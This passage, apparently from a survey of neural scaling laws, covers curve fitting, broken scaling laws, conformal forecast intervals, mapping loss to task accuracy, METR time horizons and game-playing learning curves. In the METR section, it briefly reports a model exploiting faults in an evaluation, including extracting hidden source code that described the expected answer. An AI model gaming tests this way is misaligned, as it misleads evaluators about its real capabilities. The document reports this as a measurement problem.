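*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts these measurements as support for one interpretation of a model's last layer, but says they do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* also predicts an exponent near 1 for a very wide model on a fixed dataset, but for a different reason. A stronger test would change the amount of interference and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

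Liu and colleagues expect a different kind of scaling above about 70 billion parameters, because developers have enlarged such models mainly by adding layers. Their theory gives no exponent for added layers and does not cover data.

Forecasters still have to measure the exponent for a new model, because none of these theories can supply it. The theories are more useful for identifying changes that could make an old exponent unreliable, such as a different kind of text, a dataset that has stopped growing, or a switch from wider models to deeper ones.

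### Forecasts of large runs

The most convincing tests are forecasts of training runs that had not finished. OpenAI described two in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). To predict GPT-4's final loss, its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, the largest with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using its partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. They also predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with up to a thousandth of its compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty.

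In a similar test, *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) fitted a curve to small runs and extended it about a thousandfold in compute, to models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters.

Both companies showed the match on a chart but did not give a numerical error. Companies also have more reason to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed, so we cannot infer from these cases how often such forecasts succeed.

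Tests on finished runs can measure how well a fitted curve extrapolates, though over much shorter distances. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) set aside the 10% of runs with the most compute in several published collections and predicted their losses from the rest. They compared the three-term formula with a longer one of their own. They also predicted the losses of seven larger runs from Farseer, a collection of about 400 language-model runs.

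| Forecast | Extrapolation range, in factors of ten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, final loss | 4 | Highly accurate, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 3 | Close for most groups, too optimistic for the easiest |
| DeepSeek LLM, loss of the 7B and 67B models | about 3 | Close to the curve |
| Top tenth of the Chinchilla runs (Bryant and Liu) | just beyond the fit | Typical error 2.3% with the three-term formula, 0.8% with the longer one |
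| Top tenth of the Farseer runs (Bryant and Liu) | just beyond the fit | Typical error 2.2% with the three-term formula, 0.5% with the longer one |
| Seven larger Farseer runs (Bryant and Liu) | 0.2 to 0.7 | Three-term formula too high, longer one close |

A 2% error in predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.974 nats for Chinchilla, of which only 0.157 is above the floor. An error of 2% is 0.04 nats, or a quarter of that excess. If the exponent for compute is 0.178, a model whose loss was 2% higher than predicted would need about 3.5 times the compute to reach the predicted loss.

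### The same points with and without a floor

The choice of formula can matter more than the quality of the data. The five losses in the upper part of the next table come from the corrected Chinchilla formula, at the best split for each budget, rounded to two decimal places. In this example, a forecaster treats them as measurements and does not know which formula produced them.

To fit a power law without a floor, the forecaster takes the logarithm of compute and of loss and draws the best straight line through the points. This gives

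L = 2.577 · (C/10²⁰)^(−0.0515)

Fitting a floor takes a search, because the floor, the exponent and the scale have to be chosen together. The combination with the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of the loss is

L = 1.887 + 0.665 · (C/10²⁰)^(−0.195)

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fit without a floor | Fit with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
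| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.58 | 2.55 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.42 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.31 |
| **Two factors of ten further: 10²³** | 2.03 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
| **Six factors of ten further: 10²⁷** | 1.86 | 1.12 | 1.92 |

The fit without a floor looks good within the range of the data. Its largest error is about 1%, its R² is 0.991, and its exponent is almost the same as the one Kaplan and colleagues found for compute. The only sign of a problem is that the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Two orders of magnitude beyond the data, it is 0.22 nats too low and has dropped below the floor of the formula that produced the points. At six orders of magnitude, the two forecasts differ by 0.8 nats.

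In the fit with a floor, the five points don't determine the floor precisely. Rounding the losses moved it from 1.82 to 1.89, and floors from 1.82 to 1.92 can all match the points to within 0.005 nats. These floors give forecasts of 2.03 to 2.07 at two factors of ten beyond the data and 1.86 to 1.94 at six. At six, the floor makes up more than 98% of the predicted loss, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of the floor.

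Since these points came from a formula with a floor, they cannot show that real losses have one. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. It compared several formulas on the losses of five language models as the training data grew. On runs beyond the range used for fitting, the plain power law had errors of 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a floor reduced them to between 0.03% and 0.17%.

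### What logarithmic axes hide

Toby Ord objects in *The Scaling Paradox* that the usual plots hide how slow the progress is. In Kaplan's plot, both axes cover only the range of the data, so the line runs from one corner to the other. Any power law would look equally steep plotted this way. With the same spacing on both axes, the line would be visibly shallow. Ord adds that Chinchilla's loss curve bends even on logarithmic axes, so the compute needed for each improvement grows faster than a power law would imply.

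This is a fair criticism of the plots, and a good reason to take the exponent from the formula instead of judging the slope by eye. It does not make the forecasts wrong, because they depend on the fitted constants, not on how the line is drawn. A floor on the loss would also explain the bend in Chinchilla's curve, since the loss above the floor can follow a power law while the total loss does not. On whether the returns are worth having, Ord grants that developers had room to increase compute thousands of times over, and that a small gain in accuracy might bring a large gain in revenue.

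### Breaks in the curve

A power law with a floor always falls, and it always flattens as it falls. Some measured curves do neither. In double descent, for example, a model's error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as the model grows. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that allows for such changes, which they call a broken neural scaling law. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

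Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, and x is the compute, data or model size. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the initial exponent. The break comes at x = d₁, where the exponent changes by c₁, and f₁ sets how gradual the change is. When x is far below d₁, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law plus the constant a. When x is far above d₁, the bracket becomes (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the exponent is c₀ + c₁. If c₁ is negative enough to make this sum negative, the curve turns upwards. Each further break adds another bracketed factor and three more constants.

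In their tests, this formula gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The next best formula came first on 14% and 10%. One extrapolation spanned more than a factor of 100,000. With enough breaks, however, the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit to the data is little evidence that it will hold beyond them. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the few largest runs and using the number that best predicts them.

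Bryant and Liu got worse results with the formula that has breaks when parameters and data both varied. On the Chinchilla runs with the most compute, its error was 6.7%, almost three times that of the three-term formula. It takes only one quantity as input, so they had to combine parameters and data into a single number. Another formula that takes only one quantity did just as badly, so the breaks probably didn't cause the larger error.

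A more basic difficulty is that a sharp break barely affects the loss before it happens. Suppose the exponent rises by 0.3 at a break with f₁ = 0.1. At half the scale of the break, the bracket lowers the excess loss by 0.003%, which is too little to measure. At ten times the scale of the break, it halves the excess loss. A gradual break is easier to detect. With f₁ = 1, the excess loss is 3% lower at a tenth of the scale of the break, although a curve without a break could fit some of that drop with a slightly steeper slope.

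Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average of more than 1,000 runs. When they simulated the curve without any noise, they still needed points from 415 examples onwards, so more runs below that number would not have helped.

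A forecaster therefore has to look outside the fitted curve for reasons to expect a break. One obvious reason is running out of new text. In the three-term formula, a larger model always has a lower loss. Bryant and Liu's formula adds a term for overfitting, proportional to N^γ/D^δ, where γ and δ are fitted exponents and D counts each distinct example once, even if it is repeated in training. If the supply of text is fixed, their formula predicts that the loss reaches a minimum at some model size and that larger models do worse, even with unlimited compute. They tested the formula on a published collection of runs, most of which repeated their data. For the runs with the most compute, the error was 6.0% with their formula and 9.3% with the three-term formula.

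### Recipes that stop working

A fitted curve can also predict badly because of the training settings. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Metz trained simple image classifiers with three hidden layers. Metz chose a learning rate using networks with 64 to 256 units per layer and kept it for every size. The results for eight networks, whose widths spanned more than a factor of 100, fell close to a straight line. The next network, a little over ten times as wide, did far worse than the line predicted.

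To find out why, Metz ran 432 trials, with 12 widths, 12 learning rates and 3 random starting points for each combination. Wider networks needed lower learning rates. With a lower rate, the large network would have come close to the original forecast.

One response is to treat the scaling law as a forecast of what a well-tuned model can do, and any shortfall as a sign that something needs fixing. Metz had heard that OpenAI often worked this way. This is sensible for engineers, who can search for the fault, but less helpful for judging forecasts, because anyone can blame a failed prediction on poor tuning.

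It is better to predict the settings as well as the loss. In Metz's trials, the best learning rate followed a power law in width. DeepSeek fitted similar laws for learning rate and batch size before training its larger models. Even so, Metz points out that some other setting could go wrong at ten times the scale, and that this is hard to know without training the larger model. Metz advises balancing extrapolation against real tests at larger scales. An intermediate run costs far less than the final one and can expose a bad setting in time to change it.

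### Putting an interval around the forecast

Zhao and Ren show that even if the formula is right and the recipe keeps working, an error in the exponent matters more the further the prediction is from the data. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted excess loss is off by about 5% at a factor of 100 from the middle of the data and by about 14% at a factor of a million.

The bootstrap, described in the last section, captures this kind of error. But Bryant and Liu warn that an interval based on it is too narrow for predicting a new run. Such an interval leaves out both the scatter of individual runs around the curve and any mistake in the formula.

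Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, simulated losses like those of Pythia, a public family of language models, and fitted a curve to them by ordinary least squares. The usual 95% intervals achieved only 61% joint coverage at larger scales left out of the fit. Joint coverage requires the intervals at all those scales to be right at once, which is stricter than requiring one to be right. Ten independent 95% intervals would all be right only about 60% of the time. But errors along a single curve tend to go in the same direction, so the strictness of the test probably explains only part of the shortfall.

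Their remedy is conformal prediction, which bases the width of the interval on errors that the formula made on runs outside the fit. Bryant and Liu give a version designed for extrapolation:

1. Sort the runs by compute and fit the formula to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict the loss of every run above that cut. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss.
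3. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat, stopping when it passes 85%.
4. Sort all the errors, and find the two values that leave 5% of them below and 5% above.
5. Use these two values to set the ends of a 90% interval around the new forecast.

Suppose the forecast is 1.974 nats, and 90% of the recorded errors lie between −0.01 and +0.03. The formula has overestimated the loss more often than it has underestimated it, so the interval extends further below the forecast than above it. It runs from 1.974 × e^(−0.03) to 1.974 × e^(0.01), or from 1.92 to 1.99.

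In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's simulation, a simpler version with one set of held-out runs produced wider intervals, which had joint coverage of 89.7% against a target of 90%.

The method needs enough recorded errors. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out that the guarantee fails if the permitted miss rate is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of errors. Allowing 5% of misses on each side therefore requires at least 19 errors, and a 95% interval, which allows 2.5% on each side, requires at least 39. The moving cut produces many errors from few runs, but those errors are not independent because it predicts the same large runs several times.

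Conformal prediction also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the recorded errors and the error on the new run are equally likely to occur in any order. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that their method works for any fitted scaling law and any distribution of errors, but proofs of this kind still depend on exchangeability. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that conformal intervals do not control errors outside the range of the data used to calibrate them, and a scaling forecast lies outside that range.

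Bryant and Liu's moving cut makes the assumption more reasonable over short distances, because every recorded error comes from an extrapolation. If those extrapolations reached a factor of ten beyond the fitted runs, the interval is a reasonable guide to a forecast about that far ahead. It cannot account for the larger errors expected at a factor of 10,000, or for a break or a failed recipe that did not occur in any of the earlier runs.

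## Converting predicted loss into performance on tasks

Even a perfect forecast of loss is not enough to predict what a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, most of which have little to do with any particular task. Tasks also have their own scoring rules. For example, one wrong digit in a long sum barely changes the average loss but makes the whole answer wrong. Forecasters therefore need either a second curve that maps loss to task score or a method that predicts the score without using loss.

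### Two fitted curves in a row

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted how two language models would score on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The models had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens. The method has five steps:

1. Train a set of small models. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Together these took 1% of the compute of the two large models.
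2. Measure each model's task loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. To answer a question, the model picks the option with the lowest task loss.
3. Fit the three-term Chinchilla formula to the task losses and use it to predict the large model's task loss.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that leads from task loss to accuracy. For this step they used about 1,400 measurements from the small models, most of them taken partway through training.
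5. Put the predicted task loss into that curve.

The curve in step 4 is

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is roughly the accuracy from guessing, and a + b is roughly the highest possible accuracy. Accuracy is halfway between b and a + b when L equals L₀, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

The two large models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small run. On four of the eight tasks, the predictions were within two percentage points for both models, and the average error over all eight was about four points. The worst predictions were for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Tasks whose losses fluctuated more late in training tended to have larger errors, so Bhagia and colleagues recommend measuring this noise on the largest model that is practical to train before relying on a forecast.

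### A small error on a steep curve

As an invented example, suppose a task has four options per question and the fitted constants are a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = 15 and L₀ = 0.80. The table shows what happens if the predicted loss is wrong by 5%, close to the average error Bhagia and colleagues had in step 3.

| Predicted task loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the true loss is 5% lower | Accuracy if the true loss is 5% higher |
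|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 25.8% | 26.9% | 25.4% |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 73.4% | 51.6% |
| 0.55 | 98.3% | 98.9% | 97.4% |

In the middle of the curve, the slope is ak/4, or 2.8 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss, so an error of 0.04 in the loss moves the score by about 11 points. Near either end, an error of the same relative size moves it by about a point. The problem is worse if the small models all score near 26%, because their results then give little information about where the steep part begins.

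Errors in the two curves can add up or cancel. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss was off by 7%, and the second curve was off by 8% even when given the true loss. The combined forecast was off by 17%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions outside the main eight, errors of 11% and 4% largely cancelled, leaving an error of 2%. An accurate final prediction is therefore weak evidence that both curves are right.

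One response is to fit accuracy directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Whatever increase in compute halves −log Q replaces Q with its square root. A model at 0.25 would rise to 0.50, and the same multiple of compute again would take it to 0.71. On 12 benchmarks, this formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 points for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve.

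Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in one step from parameters and tokens, their average error exceeded 30 points. But Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 80 or more, while Krajewski and colleagues went at most 6.7 times beyond their fitted runs. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, so their formula cannot predict when a model will start to succeed at a task. Their result supports using the direct method to predict the performance of the next larger model, but is little evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

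### How often scores follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow a simple function of loss. They reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. In the best case, the score follows

y = a · e^(cL) + b

where y is the score and L is the loss on a separate body of text. Plotting y against e^(cL) then gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Lourie and colleagues sorted the 46 plots by shape, without giving a numerical cut-off for a good fit. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement.

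The other 28 tasks were irregular in different ways. On some, models with lower loss scored worse, or scores rose and then fell. Other plots were too noisy to use or had no trend. On other tasks, scores stayed low and then rose sharply along an S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues count these as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, but Bhagia and colleagues chose to fit an S-shaped curve. So 39% is the share of tasks that suited a straight-line forecast, and a more flexible formula would fit more tasks.

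Changes in the set-up also altered the trends:

| What differed | Task | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to measure the loss: web pages or computer code | HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | With web pages, models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve. With code, C4 looked much better. |
| Text used to measure the loss: web pages or computer code | CoQA (questions in a conversation) | With web pages, RedPajama looked better. With code, C4 did. |
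| Research group, including the number of answer options | CommonsenseQA | One group's scores rose and fell, while the other's followed a clean trend. |
| Range of losses among the models | BoolQ | A trend appeared over a wide range but not over a narrow one. |

The gap that opened on HellaSwag and the reversal on CoQA matter most to a developer choosing between training datasets. A forecaster who keeps the training text and the test text fixed avoids both problems. The BoolQ result suggests testing a wider range of models before concluding that a task has no trend.

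Krajewski and colleagues reply that scores become predictable when the data mixture is fixed and compute passes a threshold that differs by task. But they tested only 12 popular benchmarks, and their models did little better than chance at code and maths when trained on C4 alone. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may solve some of the problems they found. Until then, a forecaster has to establish a trend for each task, using the set-up planned for the large model.

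### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were emergent, meaning that models below a certain size performed near chance and larger ones did much better. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric can create such jumps.

For example, suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right, the model has the same chance of getting each token right, and its errors are independent.

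| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the full-answer score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25 points. A forecaster who saw only the weaker models' full-answer scores could easily miss the improvement in their per-token accuracy.

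Measurements of loss support this reply. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the loss on a test set follows a power law even when accuracy on the same test never gets high. Bhagia and colleagues also found that small models improve steadily when the test compares the probabilities they give to the full text of each option, but that the ability to answer by choosing a letter such as A or B does not appear until a model has several billion parameters.

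But a smoother metric does not remove every jump. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) cites Du and colleagues' finding that accuracy on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls to a certain level. This may be because a model can give more probability to the correct option without ranking it higher, if the wrong options gain as much. Lourie and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that some jumps remained under other metrics.

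Users also often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program with one fatal mistake does not run, however probable its other tokens were. Schaeffer's reply explains how steady learning can produce a sudden rise in scores. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate a smoother quantity, as OpenAI did with the logarithm of the pass rate for GPT-4's coding score. But to predict when the useful score will rise, the forecaster must also know how it relates to the smoother quantity, and small models may succeed too rarely to reveal that relationship.

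### Fits across published models

A forecaster without money to train a set of small models can use the scores of models that other people have trained. But developers use different data and methods, so the same compute produces different results. To account for this, Ruan and colleagues (2024) assumed that scores on many benchmarks reflect a few underlying capabilities. They also assumed that families of models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities, but that the relation between capabilities and scores is the same for all families. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from smaller models. They also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps.

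Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested compute-based forecasts by fitting them to earlier models and checking them against later ones. Average scores over many benchmarks were moderately predictable. Scores on individual tasks were less predictable, though the forecasts still beat a simple per-task average. Averaging helps because errors on different tasks can offset each other, but an employer cannot tell from an average whether a model will manage one particular job. Bhagia and colleagues add that fits across different model families are less accurate for guiding the development of any one family.

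### Trends against the calendar

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots performance against the date instead of compute. It records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth per year.

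The measure has a ceiling, because a model that completes nearly all the tasks has no measurable horizon. In May 2026, METR warned on its public tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cheating can also affect the results. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that exploited faults in the test. In one attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

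In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks let METR measure more capable models on work that a program can check, but progress on those tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgement.

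A calendar trend combines the effects of compute, better methods and anything else that changed over the same years, so its slope can change even if compute keeps growing at the same rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own index of capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, a figure it called very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the explanation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in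 spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Naam's main objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He finds that AI systems inside Google reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI he gets 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of up to ten times, because an expert often finishes a task much faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses as a standard.

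These figures look low partly because of the choice of 80%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, which makes the trend hard to interpret. The figures still show that a forecast of useful work needs to use a shorter horizon than METR's, and that one-tenth of METR's may still be too long.

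### Two early positions and what happened next

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden made a two-step forecast. He first grouped the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper into 11 categories, plotted them against the logarithm of the loss, and fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves. He then used Kaplan's formulas to calculate how much compute each loss would take. The method assumes that models with the same loss do about equally well on tasks, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more text.

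Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought they were more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times more compute. Arithmetic and unscrambling words did not fit the pattern, since scores on both stayed flat and then rose quickly. He suspected these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the right method.

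In 2023 Finnveden compared the forecast with GPT-4, which had used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times as much as GPT-3. GPT-4's average score on four benchmarks was on the trend. It did better than expected on science questions and worse on two other tests. This was encouraging but not a clean test of the 2020 forecast, because by then he had replaced Kaplan's formulas with Chinchilla's, which predicted faster progress, and had added Google's PaLM to the fit. The four benchmarks were also nearly saturated.

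Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more sceptical in 2024. They argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, whereas users care about new abilities, and no known regularity guarantees that those will keep appearing. They thought developers might be able to scale models by another couple of orders of magnitude, or might already have reached the limit. They also pointed to poor results on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce a system that could match people at all economically valuable work.

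Models have since become considerably more capable, as the 2026 figures for research tasks show. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, and 99.9% with software tailored to OpenAI's models. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about unfamiliar tasks is therefore out of date. Their suggestion that progress from scaling might already be over looks too pessimistic as a guide to what developers would achieve.

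They do not refute the argument about regularities. A new ability can arrive even if nobody could have predicted it from a loss curve, and Lourie's results show how often that prediction would be difficult. The lack of a guarantee was also never evidence that new abilities would stop. The claim about scaling alone remains untested too, because recent gains in coding and maths owe much to reinforcement learning. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that training a model on its own attempts might work for code, but they expected such fields to be exceptions. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

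Reinforcement learning also makes Finnveden's forecasts harder to assess. His expectation that steady improvement would not suddenly stop has held up well, but his curves predicted benchmark scores from pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores without lowering that loss, so the resulting gains cannot confirm his curves. Forecasting those gains requires a curve fitted to results from reinforcement learning.

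## Fitting learning curves for reinforcement learning in games

Games are convenient for fitting learning curves because a computer can generate unlimited practice and score every attempt. But these curves are harder to fit than those for pretraining, because an agent produces its own data by playing, whereas a language model trains on a fixed body of text. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations and stops seeing old ones, so a curve fitted to early training may describe a different learning problem from the one the agent faces later.

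Game scores also rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to average 15 or 20.

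Two runs with identical settings can also perform very differently by chance, because they start from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial parameters and the agent's random choices. Hilton and colleagues averaged three seeds for StarPilot and the middle 16 of 20 for their simplest task, but used only one for Dota 2, which needs much more compute. They warn against conclusions that depend on the exact values of their exponents.

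### Elo ratings

In a two-player game, a rating computed from wins and losses rises more smoothly than a score. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player with rating r₁ has an expected score against a player with rating r₂ of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) applied this to AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a board game by playing against itself. Jones trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents and played them against each other to rate them, with zero representing perfect play.

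At each level of compute, Jones took the best rating that any agent had reached. These ratings start flat at the level of random play, rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flatten again at perfect play. On the rising part,

Elo = 510 · log₁₀C − 430 · S − 4,400

where S is the width of the board. On the 9 × 9 board, 10¹⁵ FLOP gives a rating of −620, or an expected score of about 3% against perfect play. Ten times the compute gives −110, or about 35%. Perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and each extra row and column multiplies that by seven. Curves fitted only to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, so a researcher could estimate the cost of a hard problem from cheap versions of it.

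Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, showed that a straight line in Elo is a power law in disguise. Give each player a strength γ, such that the expected score is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). Elo is then 400 · log₁₀γ, and a gain of c points per factor of ten in compute means that strength grows as C^(c/400). They trained AlphaZero agents on three other board games, with these results:

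| Game | Exponent for strength against compute | Elo gained from ten times the compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 1.28 | 510 | 71% |
| Connect Four (Neumann and Gros) | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware (Neumann and Gros) | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain why the slope was so much steeper for Hex. The cause may be the game itself or the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while Neumann and Gros varied only width. Either way, a forecaster cannot use the slope from one game to predict results in another.

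In Oware, the largest agents played worse than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the way the program encoded the board kept large networks from training properly. They also checked whether the networks' loss could replace Elo, by comparing the Connect Four agents' predictions with those of a perfect solver. Loss was a poor guide to playing strength, because the error in predicting who would win fell and then rose as the networks grew, even though larger networks played better.

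Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Jones tested this by rating every agent against a single strong opponent. The curves had the same shape but rose by 600 points per factor of ten instead of 510. Elo is also relative, and it stops rising once agents play perfectly.

### Exchanging training for search

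Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, guided by its network. More search makes a trained agent stronger, so extra compute can go to either training or search during play. Jones found that on the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times the compute needed about 15 times less search compute to reach the same Elo, until the search shrank to a single position.

Suppose an agent takes 10¹⁵ FLOP to train and 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP of search to play a game. Training it ten times as long takes another 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and cuts the search to 10⁹ FLOP per game. The extra training reduces total compute only if the agent plays more than about 640,000 games.

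Jones was surprised that training and search were so interchangeable, but suggested this was because search has to improve only the move at hand, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. A forecast of Elo from training compute therefore has to specify how much search the agent will use. Caballero and colleagues later extrapolated Jones's curves for search accurately with their broken scaling law.

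### Measuring performance in compute

Elo was less obviously suited to games without an opponent. Hilton and colleagues instead measured performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach the same average score. For example, if the best-sized model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP to average 15 points, a badly sized model that takes 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach that score still has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP.

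This removes the uneven spacing of the scores. The relation they fitted has the same form as Kaplan's for language models:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions, or steps of play. The other symbols are positive constants. The fitting procedure estimates these constants together with a curve that converts score into I. The only constraint on the curve is that a higher score never means a lower I. The fit excludes at least the first 1/64 of training, where the formula fitted poorly.

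According to the formula, the best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.40 to C^0.65 in StarPilot and two similar games, and as C^0.76 in one-against-one Dota 2. These exponents are in the same range as the estimates for language models, and Hilton and colleagues could not tell whether better tuning would bring them all to 0.5. The amount of training differed far more, with a model of a given size needing about 2,000 times as much on Dota 2 as on recognising handwritten digits.

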